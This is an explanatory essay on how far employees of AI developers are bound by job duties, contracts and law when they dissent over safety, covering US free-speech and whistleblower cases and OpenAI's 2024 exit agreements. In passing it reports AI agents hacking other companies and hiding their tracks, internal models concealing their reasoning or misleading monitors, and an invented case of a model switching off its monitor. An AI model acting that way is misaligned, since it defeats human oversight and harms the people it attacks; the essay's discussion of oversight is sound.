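# Employee Duty and Private Freedom in Dissent at AI Developers

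## Background: employment at an AI developer and the ways to dissent

AI developers are companies that train large artificial-intelligence models and sell access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Some of their employees work on safety, which means trying to find out what a new model could do wrong and how to prevent it. These employees and their colleagues sometimes disagree with the company's decisions. They may object in a memo, decline a task, go over a manager's head, talk to people outside the company, or leave. Their obligations as paid staff, who have promised to do certain work and keep certain secrets, can conflict with their opinions and conscience as private individuals.

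The tension became pressing in 2026, as safety incidents accumulated and staff grew more outspoken. In February, some of the researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week, as Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026). Over the summer, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, hacked into other companies and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). By autumn, staff at several developers had signed open letters, and at the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which the three dispute. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin advocates more pressure of this sort, arguing that events move so fast that there will often be no time to wait for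 legislation, and that companies fear losing staff who conclude that they work for the wrong side. He is probably right about the speed, but pressure from staff does good only where the staff have judged the danger correctly, which outsiders can seldom check.

### At-will employment

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Under California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024), a job with no fixed term "may be terminated at the will of either party on notice to the other". Lawyers call this at-will employment. Either the company or the employee can end the job without a good reason. Some version of this rule is the default across the United States, although many public employees and workers under union contracts are protected from dismissal without just cause. In most European legal systems, the employer is also expected to justify a dismissal.

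The California Supreme Court's *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000) shows how far the at-will rule goes. John Guz joined the engineering company Bechtel in 1971 and received raises, promotions and generally favourable reviews for two decades. In 1993 he lost his job after the company closed his unit and moved its work to another office. He argued, among other things, that the stated reason was a pretext and that Bechtel had ignored its own procedures. He relied on the duty of good faith and fair dealing, which California law reads into every contract. The court held that this duty governs how the parties carry out the terms they agreed on and cannot add new ones, so it does not restrict a contract that lets either side end the job "for any or no reason".

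The court did accept, however, that specific provisions in Bechtel's written personnel policies might have given Guz contractual rights, and that a trial could be needed to settle the question. By the same reasoning, a developer that promises in writing not to punish staff for raising safety concerns may be contractually bound by that promise. Much would depend on the wording and on whether the same handbook also states that employment remains at will.

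Legislatures and courts have made exceptions to the rule. For example, an employer may not dismiss someone because of race or sex or, in most states, for refusing to break the law. Some statutes also forbid retaliation, which means dismissing or otherwise harming an employee because of a report or an opinion. A disclosure covered by such a statute is called a protected disclosure. Legal claims in disputes about dissent nearly always depend on these exceptions. A dismissed engineer has no claim merely because the company treated her unfairly or because she was right about the model.

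A few people get much more leverage from the labour market than from the law. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that leading researchers are so scarce that competition drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that company policies leave them largely free to post their views about the industry. Researchers and other employees told her that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to what it sees in its own technology. Employees have this kind of leverage only while the company badly wants to keep them. An engineer two years into her first job has the same legal position as a famous scientist but very little of the bargaining power.

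### Why the First Amendment does not reach a private employer

The First Amendment, the clause of the US Constitution that protects free speech, does not stop a private company from firing someone over something they said, though Americans who lose a job this way often appeal to it. The amendment's text restricts Congress, and the Fourteenth Amendment later extended the restriction to state and local government. Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's statement in *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019) that the free speech clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". In that case, a private corporation that ran Manhattan's public-access television channels had barred two people from them, which the two believed was punishment for a film they had made. They lost because the Supreme Court did not regard the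 corporation as part of the government.

A private body can count as a "state actor" in exceptional cases. *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019), the Harvard Law Review's note on the decision, lists three routes: the government compelled the act, entwined itself with the private body in carrying out that body's functions, or delegated a public function to it. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy cites a 1982 Supreme Court ruling that public money is not enough. The post also names employers among the private institutions that the First Amendment does not cover. So an AI developer does not take on the duties of a government employer merely by selling its models to the Pentagon. An engineer might have a constitutional argument, however, if federal officials had ordered the company to dismiss her for her views.

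A government scientist can therefore raise a constitutional claim, within limits, that a scientist at OpenAI cannot. Any protection the OpenAI scientist has must come from a statute, a court-made exception to at-will employment, or a contract.

### What a safety engineer does and can see

The three people OpenAI dismissed in October have described the work in some detail. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight committees, list the jobs they held. These included:

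- alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend;
- research on monitorability, which asks whether the reasoning a model writes out before it answers lets people see what it is doing;
- safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use;
- the inquiry into the summer's most serious hack, in which one of the three was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI.

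Safety staff, they write, "see risks before anyone else". They are a party to a dispute and have reason to stress how much the company needs people like them, but their access supports the claim. An engineer inside the company can test a model months before its release, remove its safeguards, and read its raw reasoning and the logs of what it did, while the public can test it only after release and with the safeguards on. Independent researchers get a similar view when the company grants it. KJZZ notes that OpenAI let METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the summer's hack.

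The gap between the two views widened during the year. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, who said human control was falling dangerously behind the power of the models. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the article, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. Two dozen is a large number of sources, but readers have no test results to examine and must decide how far to trust unnamed insiders, as outsiders in this field usually must.

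An engineer's view also has gaps. She knows her test well, but she may not know what another team has built around the model, which customers will get it, or what a second evaluation found. Her manager may know all of that, so when the two disagree about a release, the manager may be better informed even though the engineer is closer to the danger.

### An invented example

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer tests a new model before release. The company runs a monitor, a separate program that watches what the model does and alerts a human when something looks wrong. In her test, the model finds the monitor and switches it off. She tells her manager, who reads the result, concludes that the remaining safeguards are good enough, and decides to release the model on schedule.

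The engineer and her manager disagree about how large a risk is and whether the company should take it, as in most safety disputes at AI developers. Nobody in this story has lied, and perhaps nobody has broken a law, unlike in the textbook case of an accountant who discovers fraud.

People who argue about what she should do next tend not to distinguish between what her job demands, what the law protects, and what morality permits or requires.

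Her duties as an employee come from her contract, her manager's legitimate instructions, company policy and the standards of her profession. They clearly include running the test honestly and reporting the result to whoever makes the decision. It is less clear whether they include continuing to object after the decision.

Most of the ways an employee might dissent are lawful, in the sense that nobody would prosecute her for them. But under at-will employment, the company can dismiss her for many of them. An act is protected only if the law forbids the company to punish her for it.

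An act is morally permitted if doing it would not be wrong, and morally required if not doing it would be wrong. The employee might be permitted to give up her career over the monitor without being required to.

The answers can differ for the same act. If she gives the test result to a journalist, she almost certainly breaches her contract and may well have no legal protection, yet she might be morally justified if the danger is grave and every internal route has failed. If she reports it to an agency under a statute that protects her, the company cannot legally retaliate, but she could still be acting carelessly if she never checked whether the test was sound. An employee who breaches company policy on grounds of conscience may therefore have done nothing wrong and still have no right to keep her job.

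### What the engineer could do

She has at least eight courses open to her, and she can combine them.

| Act | What she does | Inside or outside | Open or secret | What she conveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write it in her report | She records the result and her advice in the risk report her manager assigned | Inside | Open | Confidential fact and professional judgement |
| Take it to the board | She brings the result to the directors, over her manager's head | Inside | Usually open | Confidential fact and professional judgement |
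| Refuse to sign off | She tells her manager that she will not approve the release, and why | Inside | Open | Her judgement |
| Block the release | She uses her own access to the company's systems to stop the launch | Inside | Either | Possibly nothing |
| Tell an outside evaluator | She describes the result to an independent organisation that the company lets examine its models or safety practices | Outside, often by the company's invitation | Open if the company has approved it, otherwise usually secret | Confidential fact |
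| Tell a regulator or the press | She gives the result to a public authority or a journalist | Outside | Usually secret at first | Confidential fact |
| Post her opinion | She writes under her own name that the company releases models too early | Outside | Open | Opinion |
| Resign and speak | She leaves and explains publicly why | Outside | Open | Opinion, perhaps confidential fact |

The report is official-duty speech because her job requires her to write it. A letter to the board is not part of her assigned work. If company rules let any employee write to the directors, the letter is an ordinary use of an open channel. If the rules send all such matters through her manager, the letter is a bypass, even though it stays inside the company. A bypass means taking a matter to a person, or by a route, that company rules do not authorise.

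Refusing to sign off on a release and blocking it can both leave the model unreleased, but they are different forms of dissent. An employee who refuses on moral grounds and says so openly is engaging in conscientious refusal. She withdraws her own work and leaves the decision with her manager, who can ask someone else to sign. If she instead revokes the credentials that the launch depends on, she makes the decision for him. This is an override, the use of access or position to stop or reverse a decision that one has no authority to make. If the company had given her a veto over releases, she could stop the launch by withholding her signature without overriding anyone.

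The company has invited the outside evaluator in, and talking to it may be part of the engineer's job, so the same conversation can be routine work or a leak depending on what the company has approved. A regulator works for the public and a journalist for readers, and the company has usually not approved disclosure to either. The regulator may have legal power to act and can often keep the information confidential, while the journalist can only publicise it. Disclosure to either can be whistleblowing, in which a current or former member of an organisation reports wrongdoing or danger within it to someone able to act.

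When she posts her opinion, she acts as a private citizen, not as an employee, and she reveals no secret. If she added a clause about the monitor, she would be disclosing confidential information. Even without that clause, readers who know where she works will guess that a test result lies behind her opinion, so the separation between her private speech and her confidential work is not quite complete.

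If she resigns, she no longer has to follow her manager's instructions or fear dismissal, but her promises of confidentiality usually remain in force. She also loses her access, so she can no longer check whether the company has fixed the monitor.

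## When someone speaks as an employee and when as a citizen

American courts have worked out the boundary between employee and citizen mainly in First Amendment cases brought by government workers. The leading decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), therefore does not bind OpenAI, Anthropic or any other private company. It still matters to their staff because the legislatures and judges who write and apply the statutes that do cover private workers must also decide whether to protect a warning that the employee was paid to give.

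Under the constitutional test, a court first asks whether the employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern, and her claim fails if she did not. If she did, the court asks whether the government, as her employer, had an adequate reason to treat her differently from any other member of the public.

### Pickering and Connick

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) began with a letter to a local newspaper. Marvin Pickering taught at a public high school in Illinois, where the school board had asked voters for money four times in under four years. After voters turned down the last request, he wrote that the board spent too much on athletics and had not told taxpayers its real reasons for wanting the money. He also accused the superintendent of trying to stop teachers from opposing one of the proposals. The board fired him. The Illinois courts upheld the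 dismissal on the ground that he had given up the right to make such statements about the schools when he took the job.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It weighed Pickering's interest, as a citizen, in commenting on public matters against the state's interest in running an efficient service. He did not work closely with the people he criticised, so the letter did not threaten discipline or harmony among colleagues. Nobody had shown that the letter harmed the schools, and almost everyone except the board had greeted it with "massive apathy and total disbelief". Some of his figures were wrong, but the board could have published the correct ones, which were on the public record. The errors did not justify firing him without proof that he had made false statements knowingly or recklessly.

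The justices' caveats suggest that a government engineer who published a test result would have a harder case. They noted that in some posts the need for confidentiality might be so great that even an accurate public statement would justify dismissal. They also left open whether an employer could require employees to check their statements carefully when they have better access to the facts than the public and an error would be hard to rebut. An unpublished test of an unreleased AI model fits that description fairly well. The justices also did not decide whether an employer may require employees to take complaints to their superiors first.

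In *Connick v. Myers* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court explained what counts as a matter of public concern. Sheila Myers, an assistant district attorney in New Orleans, objected to a transfer. She then gave 15 colleagues a questionnaire about transfers, office morale, the need for a grievance committee, their confidence in supervisors and whether they felt pressure to work in political campaigns. One of her superiors told the district attorney, Harry Connick, that she was creating a "mini-insurrection". Connick fired her, saying that she had refused the transfer and that the questionnaire was insubordination.

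The Court held that all but one of her topics were part of her dispute over the transfer. When an employee speaks only about matters of personal interest, federal judges ordinarily will not review the dismissal, even if it was unfair. The question about campaign pressure concerned the public, but that did not outweigh Connick's reasonable belief that the questionnaire would disrupt the office and undermine his authority.

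By this standard, a survey on whether colleagues trust the head of safety would probably count as office politics, while a memo showing that a monitor does not work would raise a public matter. Disputes often involve both. A researcher who has just lost an argument about her team's budget may also be right about the model, and judges have to look at the content, form and context of what she said to decide which kind of dispute it is.

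### Garcetti and the prosecutor's memo

Richard Ceballos was a supervising prosecutor in Los Angeles County. In February 2000 a defence lawyer told him that a deputy sheriff had used an inaccurate affidavit to obtain a search warrant. Ceballos visited the location and concluded that the affidavit contained serious misrepresentations, such as a mention of tyre tracks on a roadway whose surface, in some places, could hardly have shown any. He wrote a memo to his supervisors recommending that they drop the case. After a heated meeting with the sheriff's department, the supervisors went ahead with the case, and the trial judge rejected the challenge to the warrant. Ceballos said that his supervisors then reassigned him, moved him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion because of the memo. The supervisors denied retaliating.

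The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Ceballos by five votes to four because he wrote the memo as a requirement of his job. It did not matter that he had spoken inside the office or that the memo concerned his work. In *Givhan* (1979), the Court had already extended constitutional protection to a teacher who complained privately to her principal about racial bias in hiring. Both sides agreed that Ceballos's job required the memo, so the justices gave no full account of how to identify an employee's duties. They said only that the inquiry is practical, that a written job description does not settle it, and that employers cannot shrink their employees' rights by writing excessively broad descriptions.

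Justice Anthony Kennedy's argument for the majority runs roughly as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects the liberties that public employees have as private citizens.
2. Ceballos wrote the memo because writing such memos was part of what the county employed him to do.
3. Speech that owes its existence to an employee's professional responsibilities is something the employer has "commissioned or created".
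4. An employer may control what it has commissioned or created.
5. Disciplining the employee over such speech therefore takes away no liberty he had as a private citizen, and a court has nothing to weigh.

Kennedy also argued on practical grounds that supervisors must be able to make sure official communications are accurate and show sound judgement, because those communications have official consequences. If every memo could lead to a constitutional claim, he reasoned, judges would be overseeing ordinary exchanges between managers and staff. He added that employers who want to hear criticism can create internal channels for it, and that people who expose wrongdoing can turn to whistleblower statutes.

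### Testing the argument

Nobody in the case disputed the claim about Ceballos's duties. The word "commissioned" is more difficult, because the county had asked Ceballos for an honest assessment of a prosecution, not for a particular conclusion. Justice David Souter stressed this difference in a dissent that Justices Stevens and Ginsburg joined. Governments do hire some people to deliver a fixed message. In the precedent behind Kennedy's argument, the Court had let the federal government forbid staff at the family-planning projects it funded from counselling patients in favour of abortion. But the county paid Ceballos to act honestly, competently and within the Constitution, not to deliver a set message. A company that assigns an engineer to test a monitor is in much the same position, since it has ordered a test and would be unlikely to admit to ordering a passing result.

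The claim that an employer may control what it commissions also conflates the power to decide what to do with a report with the power to punish its author. A manager who receives a report may correct it, reject it or release the model regardless. The manager also needs the power to punish when a report is careless, but it is much less clear why that power is needed when the report is accurate but inconvenient. Justice John Paul Stevens asked in a dissent what should happen when a supervisor dislikes a memo only because it reveals facts the supervisor would rather keep hidden. One of his examples was an engineer who lost his job after reporting to his supervisors that contractors were failing to complete work on a dam, which might be structurally unsound as a result. The power to fire that engineer does not improve the quality of official work.

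Kennedy's conclusion depends on private citizens having no equivalent of a prosecutor's memo, so that a prosecutor who loses the freedom to write one loses nothing that other citizens have. That is true, but the earlier cases had also rested on the public's interest in hearing from people who know what is going on inside an agency. Souter pointed out that this interest does not shrink when they speak as part of their work. He thought it might well be greater, since their duties give them their close knowledge of the subject.

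The majority's practical case is stronger. Judges cannot easily tell whether an employee was dismissed for writing a bad memo or an unwelcome one, and employees who have written bad memos will usually believe they were punished for candour. Souter would have let employees sue over job-related speech only on grave subjects, such as official dishonesty or threats to health and safety, and only if they had met high standards of responsibility in how they spoke. He argued that courts could handle such claims. Some federal appeals courts had accepted claims like Ceballos's for years, and Ceballos's lawyer counted only about 70 cases a year in the appeals courts and 100 in the trial courts.

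Justice Stephen Breyer, who also dissented, doubted that Souter's filter would screen out many cases, because police officers, building inspectors, hospital workers and many others deal with health and safety every day. He also thought that a lawsuit can interfere with management even when the employer wins. He preferred a narrower exception for cases in which professional rules and the Constitution both oblige the employee to speak. A prosecutor qualifies because both require him to give the defence evidence that helps the accused. Souter's exception would probably help a government engineer who tested AI models and reported a failed monitor, but Breyer's would not, because the Constitution does not require her to report it.

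Souter's approach seems better for safety work, mainly because a test leaves evidence. A court can check an engineer's logs to see whether she reported responsibly, and an expert can often run the test again. Courts are badly placed to judge whether the remaining safeguards were good enough, but they would not need to judge that to decide whether someone had punished her for an honest result.

Under the majority's rule, a person whose job is to warn has the least constitutional protection when she gives a warning. Souter pointed out that the teacher in *Givhan* could complain to the principal about discriminatory hiring and keep her constitutional claim, while a school personnel officer who made the same complaint would lose his because hiring is his job. Stevens called it perverse to give employees a reason to voice their concerns publicly before talking frankly to their superiors. Kennedy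 answered that an employer troubled by this can set up a receptive internal procedure, but the employers most likely to punish a warning are presumably the least likely to set one up.

Souter feared that employers would respond by widening their job descriptions. At an AI developer, the danger would come from an innocent-looking policy that safety is everybody's job, which would make any employee's warnings look like job duties. Kennedy's practical test should prevent this if the policy is only a slogan, but not if the company really expects all its staff to file safety reports.

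### Lane and knowledge gained at work

Some lower courts took Kennedy's phrase about speech that "owes its existence" to a job literally, until the U.S. Supreme Court corrected them in *Lane v. Franks* (2014). Edward Lane ran a programme for underprivileged young people at a community college in Alabama. When he audited its finances, he found that Suzanne Schmitz, a state legislator on the payroll, was not turning up for work. He fired her, although the college's president and its lawyer had warned him that doing so could have repercussions. Federal prosecutors charged her with fraud and theft over the roughly $177,000 she had collected, and Lane testified under subpoena at her two trials, the second of which ended in conviction. The college's new president, Steve Franks, later dismissed Lane and 28 others, citing the budget, and then reversed all the dismissals except Lane's and one other.

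The appeals court held that Lane had testified as an employee, because he was describing things he had done and learned at work. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reading. It said the test is whether the speech is itself ordinarily within the scope of the employee's duties, "not whether it merely concerns those duties". Everyone who testifies in court owes the public the truth, whatever they may also owe an employer. The college had no competing interest that could justify punishing Lane's speech, since nobody had shown that his testimony was false or that he had needlessly disclosed confidential information. Lane still could not recover damages from Franks personally, because the law had been unclear when Franks fired him. The Court returned the claims against the college's current president to the lower courts.

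*Lane* narrows Kennedy's premise considerably. Lane's testimony owed its existence to his work in an ordinary sense, since he could not have given it if he had never held the job, yet he gave it as a citizen. Similarly, in Ceballos's own case, the Court left the lower courts to consider whether his supervisors had unlawfully punished him for speaking about the affidavit at a meeting of a lawyers' association, even though that talk overlapped with his unprotected memo.

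The justices did not decide whether employees speak as citizens when testifying is part of their job, as it is for police officers and laboratory analysts. In a concurring opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas noted that the question is also unsettled for witnesses whom an employer has chosen to speak on its behalf.

### The same exclusion in whistleblower law

Kennedy had called the whistleblower statutes a "powerful network" and cited the main federal one, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, as an example. Souter replied that judges had already read the same exclusion into that Act, referring to the Federal Circuit's *Huffman v. OPM* (2001). That court, which hears most such appeals, had ruled that the Act did not cover disclosures of wrongdoing that employees make in the course of their official duties, or complaints to a supervisor about the supervisor's own misconduct. Five days after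 the ruling, Elaine Kaplan, the official responsible for protecting federal whistleblowers, publicly criticised it in the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Expresses Concern Over Court's Narrow Interpretation* (2001).

Huffman's case had reached the court from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals. When the MSPB decided *Kenneth D. Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management*, its vice chair, Beth Slavet, objected to the court's earlier precedents. She wrote that they forced an employee who suspected his supervisor to go outside the chain of command to gain protection, and that Congress had not intended this. The MSPB has held that an employee makes a protected disclosure when he goes outside the chain of command because local managers have failed to act. In this period, a federal worker who followed the normal procedure could therefore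 be worse off than a colleague who bypassed it.

Lawsuits then depended on job descriptions. One administrative judge dismissed a federal employee's claim because his job included finding places where compliance could be improved. An employee of the Drug Enforcement Administration kept his case alive by arguing that his reports fell outside his normal duties. In both disputes, it would have helped the employee to show that safety or legality was not part of his job.

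Congress rejected most of this in 2012. Under the new law, a disclosure does not lose protection because the employee made it to a supervisor or to someone involved in the wrongdoing. Congress also restored protection for disclosures made in the normal course of duties, but required these employees to show that the agency had acted in reprisal. In 2017 it limited that requirement to people whose main job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing. Other federal employees need only show that the disclosure contributed to the decision against them, which is considerably easier.

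Private employment law has its own version of the exclusion, which lawyers call the manager rule. A standard example is *McKenzie v. Renberg's Inc.* (1996). McKenzie was a personnel director whose duties included monitoring her company's compliance with wage law. She warned that the company might be breaking the overtime rules, and it fired her about two weeks later. The federal appeals court in Denver held that she had merely been doing her job. The federal wage statute would have protected her only if she had stepped outside her role as the company's representative and taken a position against it, for instance by threatening a claim or helping other workers bring one.

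The rule's defenders say that without it, almost everything a compliance officer does would count as protected activity, and the company could not tell when she had become its opponent. This worry seems overstated, because a ban on retaliation still lets the company dismiss her for poor work, and she has to prove that it dismissed her for the warning. Courts disagree about how far the rule extends. In *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015), the federal appeals court in Richmond refused to apply it to the main statute against employment discrimination, partly because doing so would strip protection from the people best placed to report discrimination.

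### California's opposite choice

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) forbids public and private employers to retaliate against an employee for disclosing certain information, "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Kennedy cited the section in 2006 as one of the alternatives open to people in Ceballos's position, but California's legislature did not add the clause on job duties until 2013. The clause was still in the code in 2026.

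The wording separates the two powers that Kennedy had combined. A manager in California can still reject an engineer's report, ask for a better one or release the model anyway, but if the law covers the report, he cannot punish her for making it. An employer that punishes her faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee, in addition to other remedies. A court may also order the employer to pay her legal fees.

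The section has important limits for AI employees. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation, so the section does not cover dangers that break no rule. She must disclose the information to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over her, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry. The section also does not protect employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. California's newer AI safety law, SB 53, goes further on job duties by limiting its special protections to employees responsible for dealing with the most serious risks. It therefore requires the kind of safety role that would have defeated a claim in *Huffman*.

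### The engineer's result in three forms

The engineer whose model switched off its monitor could put the result in her assigned report, email it to the board of directors, or tell a state legislator. The constitutional rule and the Whistleblower Protection Act cover only government workers, so in their rows of the table she does the same work in a federal laboratory and emails the head of the agency instead of the board.

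| Rule | Assigned report | Email to the board | Told to a legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment after *Garcetti* and *Lane* | No protection | Depends on whether briefing the board is really part of her job | Usually citizen speech, but the court then weighs confidentiality against her |
| Whistleblower Protection Act under *Huffman* | No protection | Protected if her superiors had ignored the danger | Protected, unless a law required secrecy |
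| The same Act as amended | Protected | Protected | Protected, unless a law required secrecy |
| Manager rule, where a court applies it | Probably no protection | Uncertain, since she may still be acting for the company | Better chance, if the statute covers disclosure to legislators |
| California's Section 1102.5 | Protected if she reasonably believes the result shows a violation of law | Probably the same | Protected for evidence given to an official inquiry; uncertain for a private conversation |

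The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even where nobody has broken a law, so a report of a failed monitor might qualify. The amended Act places a heavier burden of proof on employees whose principal function is to investigate wrongdoing. She tests software, so that burden probably would not apply to her.

The email to the board is the hardest to classify, because it could contain the same paragraph as her report. If she presents results to the directors every quarter, a court would probably treat the email as part of her work. If she has never written to them before, it looks more like the act of a citizen. The federal appeals court for the western states took roughly this view in *Dahlia v. Rodriguez* (2013), reasoning that a public employee who goes outside the chain of command is unlikely to be speaking as part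 of the job. Under California's section, her usual duties make no difference. The open question is whether directors count as people with authority over her, and they very likely do, since the board oversees the managers who run the company.

If she speaks to a legislator on her own initiative, *Lane* prevents a court from treating her as an employee merely because she learned the result at work. In an older case that *Connick* cites with approval, the Supreme Court recognised the free-speech interest of a state college teacher who testified before committees of the Texas legislature. Her position would be weaker if the laboratory had sent her to brief the legislator. Even if she spoke as a citizen, she could lose at the second step, because *Pickering* and *Lane* both leave room for an employer to object that she revealed secrets.

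At a private developer in California, her claim would depend on whether the failed monitor showed a violation of law. If it did, section 1102.5 would cover the report, probably the email, and what she told the legislator if she gave it as evidence to a committee's inquiry. If the release was dangerous but lawful, the section would cover none of the three, and she would need another statute or a promise from the company.

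### What Garcetti is worth in a private company

Kennedy said that government employers, like private ones, need considerable control over what their employees say and do. That part of his reasoning also applies to AI developers. A developer must be able to judge whether its safety reports are accurate and overrule those it finds unpersuasive, and an engineer has no right to have her recommendation adopted just because it is sincere.

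Much of the rest of Kennedy's reasoning does not apply to private companies. He was reluctant to let federal judges supervise how government runs, because he thought this inconsistent with federalism and the separation of powers. A judge who enforces a state statute protecting employees of private companies intrudes on neither. Kennedy could also reassure public employees that statutes would protect them where the Constitution did not. If the statute that covers an engineer at a private company excludes warnings given as part of the job, she may have no other protection. The case for a statute that expressly covers such warnings, as California's does, is therefore stronger for private companies than for government.

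The distinction in *Lane* between speech and its subject can still help a company and its staff agree on who is speaking. A risk report goes out in the company's name, and the company may decide what its official position is. An essay by the engineer on whether developers release models too early is her own, even if she learned everything she knows about the subject at work. Whether a private employer may fire her for the essay is a separate question that depends mostly on state law.

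## Confidentiality, loyalty and exit agreements

An engineer who publishes an essay on her own behalf can still break a promise to her employer by doing so. People who join an AI developer usually make several such promises on their first day, and some companies have demanded another from departing employees.

### What an employee promises

Every employee owes the employer a duty of loyalty, even without signing an agreement. She must not act against the company's interests within the scope of her job, for instance by steering customers to a rival she plans to join. She owes this duty to the company rather than to her manager personally, so reporting a failed monitor is loyal even if the manager would prefer not to know. A letter to the directors is also hard to call disloyal, although it may break a rule about reporting channels.

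Most of an employee's duty to her employer ends with the job, but the obligation not to use or reveal confidential information survives. That obligation has limits. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, a summary of case law that American judges often consult, says that an agent need not conceal that the person she works for is committing or about to commit a crime.

Trade-secret law applies even without a contract. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines a trade secret as business or technical information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it. The protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. An engineer who moves to a competitor can take her general skills but not her old employer's secret training methods.

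A confidentiality agreement, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, usually covers much more than commercially valuable information. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, defines confidential information as anything nonpublic about a company, including internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. Employees typically sign such an agreement when they join, and it normally still binds them after they leave.

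A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can forbid true statements that reveal nothing secret. Employees have no such duty unless they agree to it. Companies usually get that agreement by offering severance pay when someone leaves, and the duty lasts as long as the contract says.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and offered in return only what they had already earned. Much of an OpenAI employee's pay is company equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule. On 17 May, Vox (2024) reported that people who refused to sign the exit papers could lose all their vested equity. According to a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog that day, the agreement banned criticism of OpenAI for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated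 it.

Documents that Vox published five days later show how the company applied pressure. In a separation letter, the company told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. In two cases the exit papers expired after only seven days, and a company representative refused one person's request for another week to review them. Most people gave in. When one hired a lawyer instead, the company threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their shares. He would have kept his equity but might never have been able to sell it. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

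Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts the equity he risked at about $2 million. In a discussion that simeon_c began on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Kokotajlo estimated it at 85% of his family's net worth. He had no particular revelation in mind and said he was not yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality promise he had made on joining still applied, so he was risking the money mainly for the freedom to express an opinion.

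Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But the letter that accompanied OpenAI's *General Release* bore Kwon's name as general counsel. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation documents of the company that handled the equity, and clauses in those documents let OpenAI cancel vested holdings and decide who could sell. Because he signed the documents, he is responsible for those clauses whether or not he had read them.

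OpenAI backed down on 23 May, telling former employees in a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles that it would not cancel any vested units "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". This appears to have preserved Kokotajlo's equity. The company also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed them, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says that this freed a majority of past employees. On tender offers, OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not promise to let critics sell.

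A court might well have refused to enforce the agreement. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people equity they already owned. OpenAI could have argued that the equity had always depended on signing a release, but a release ordinarily gives up legal claims, and few people would expect it to include lifelong silence. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, where former staff disclosed what they had signed, one signatory reported legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. This person had sold their OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest with the work of METR, the outside evaluator. But someone with a week to decide and most of her savings at stake may sign even an agreement that a court would not enforce.

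### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
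2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risks with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

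The signatories argued that companies know far more than outsiders about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Staff could provide some of the missing oversight, but confidentiality agreements let them raise their concerns only with the company that might be ignoring them. Ordinary whistleblower law did not solve the problem because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated.

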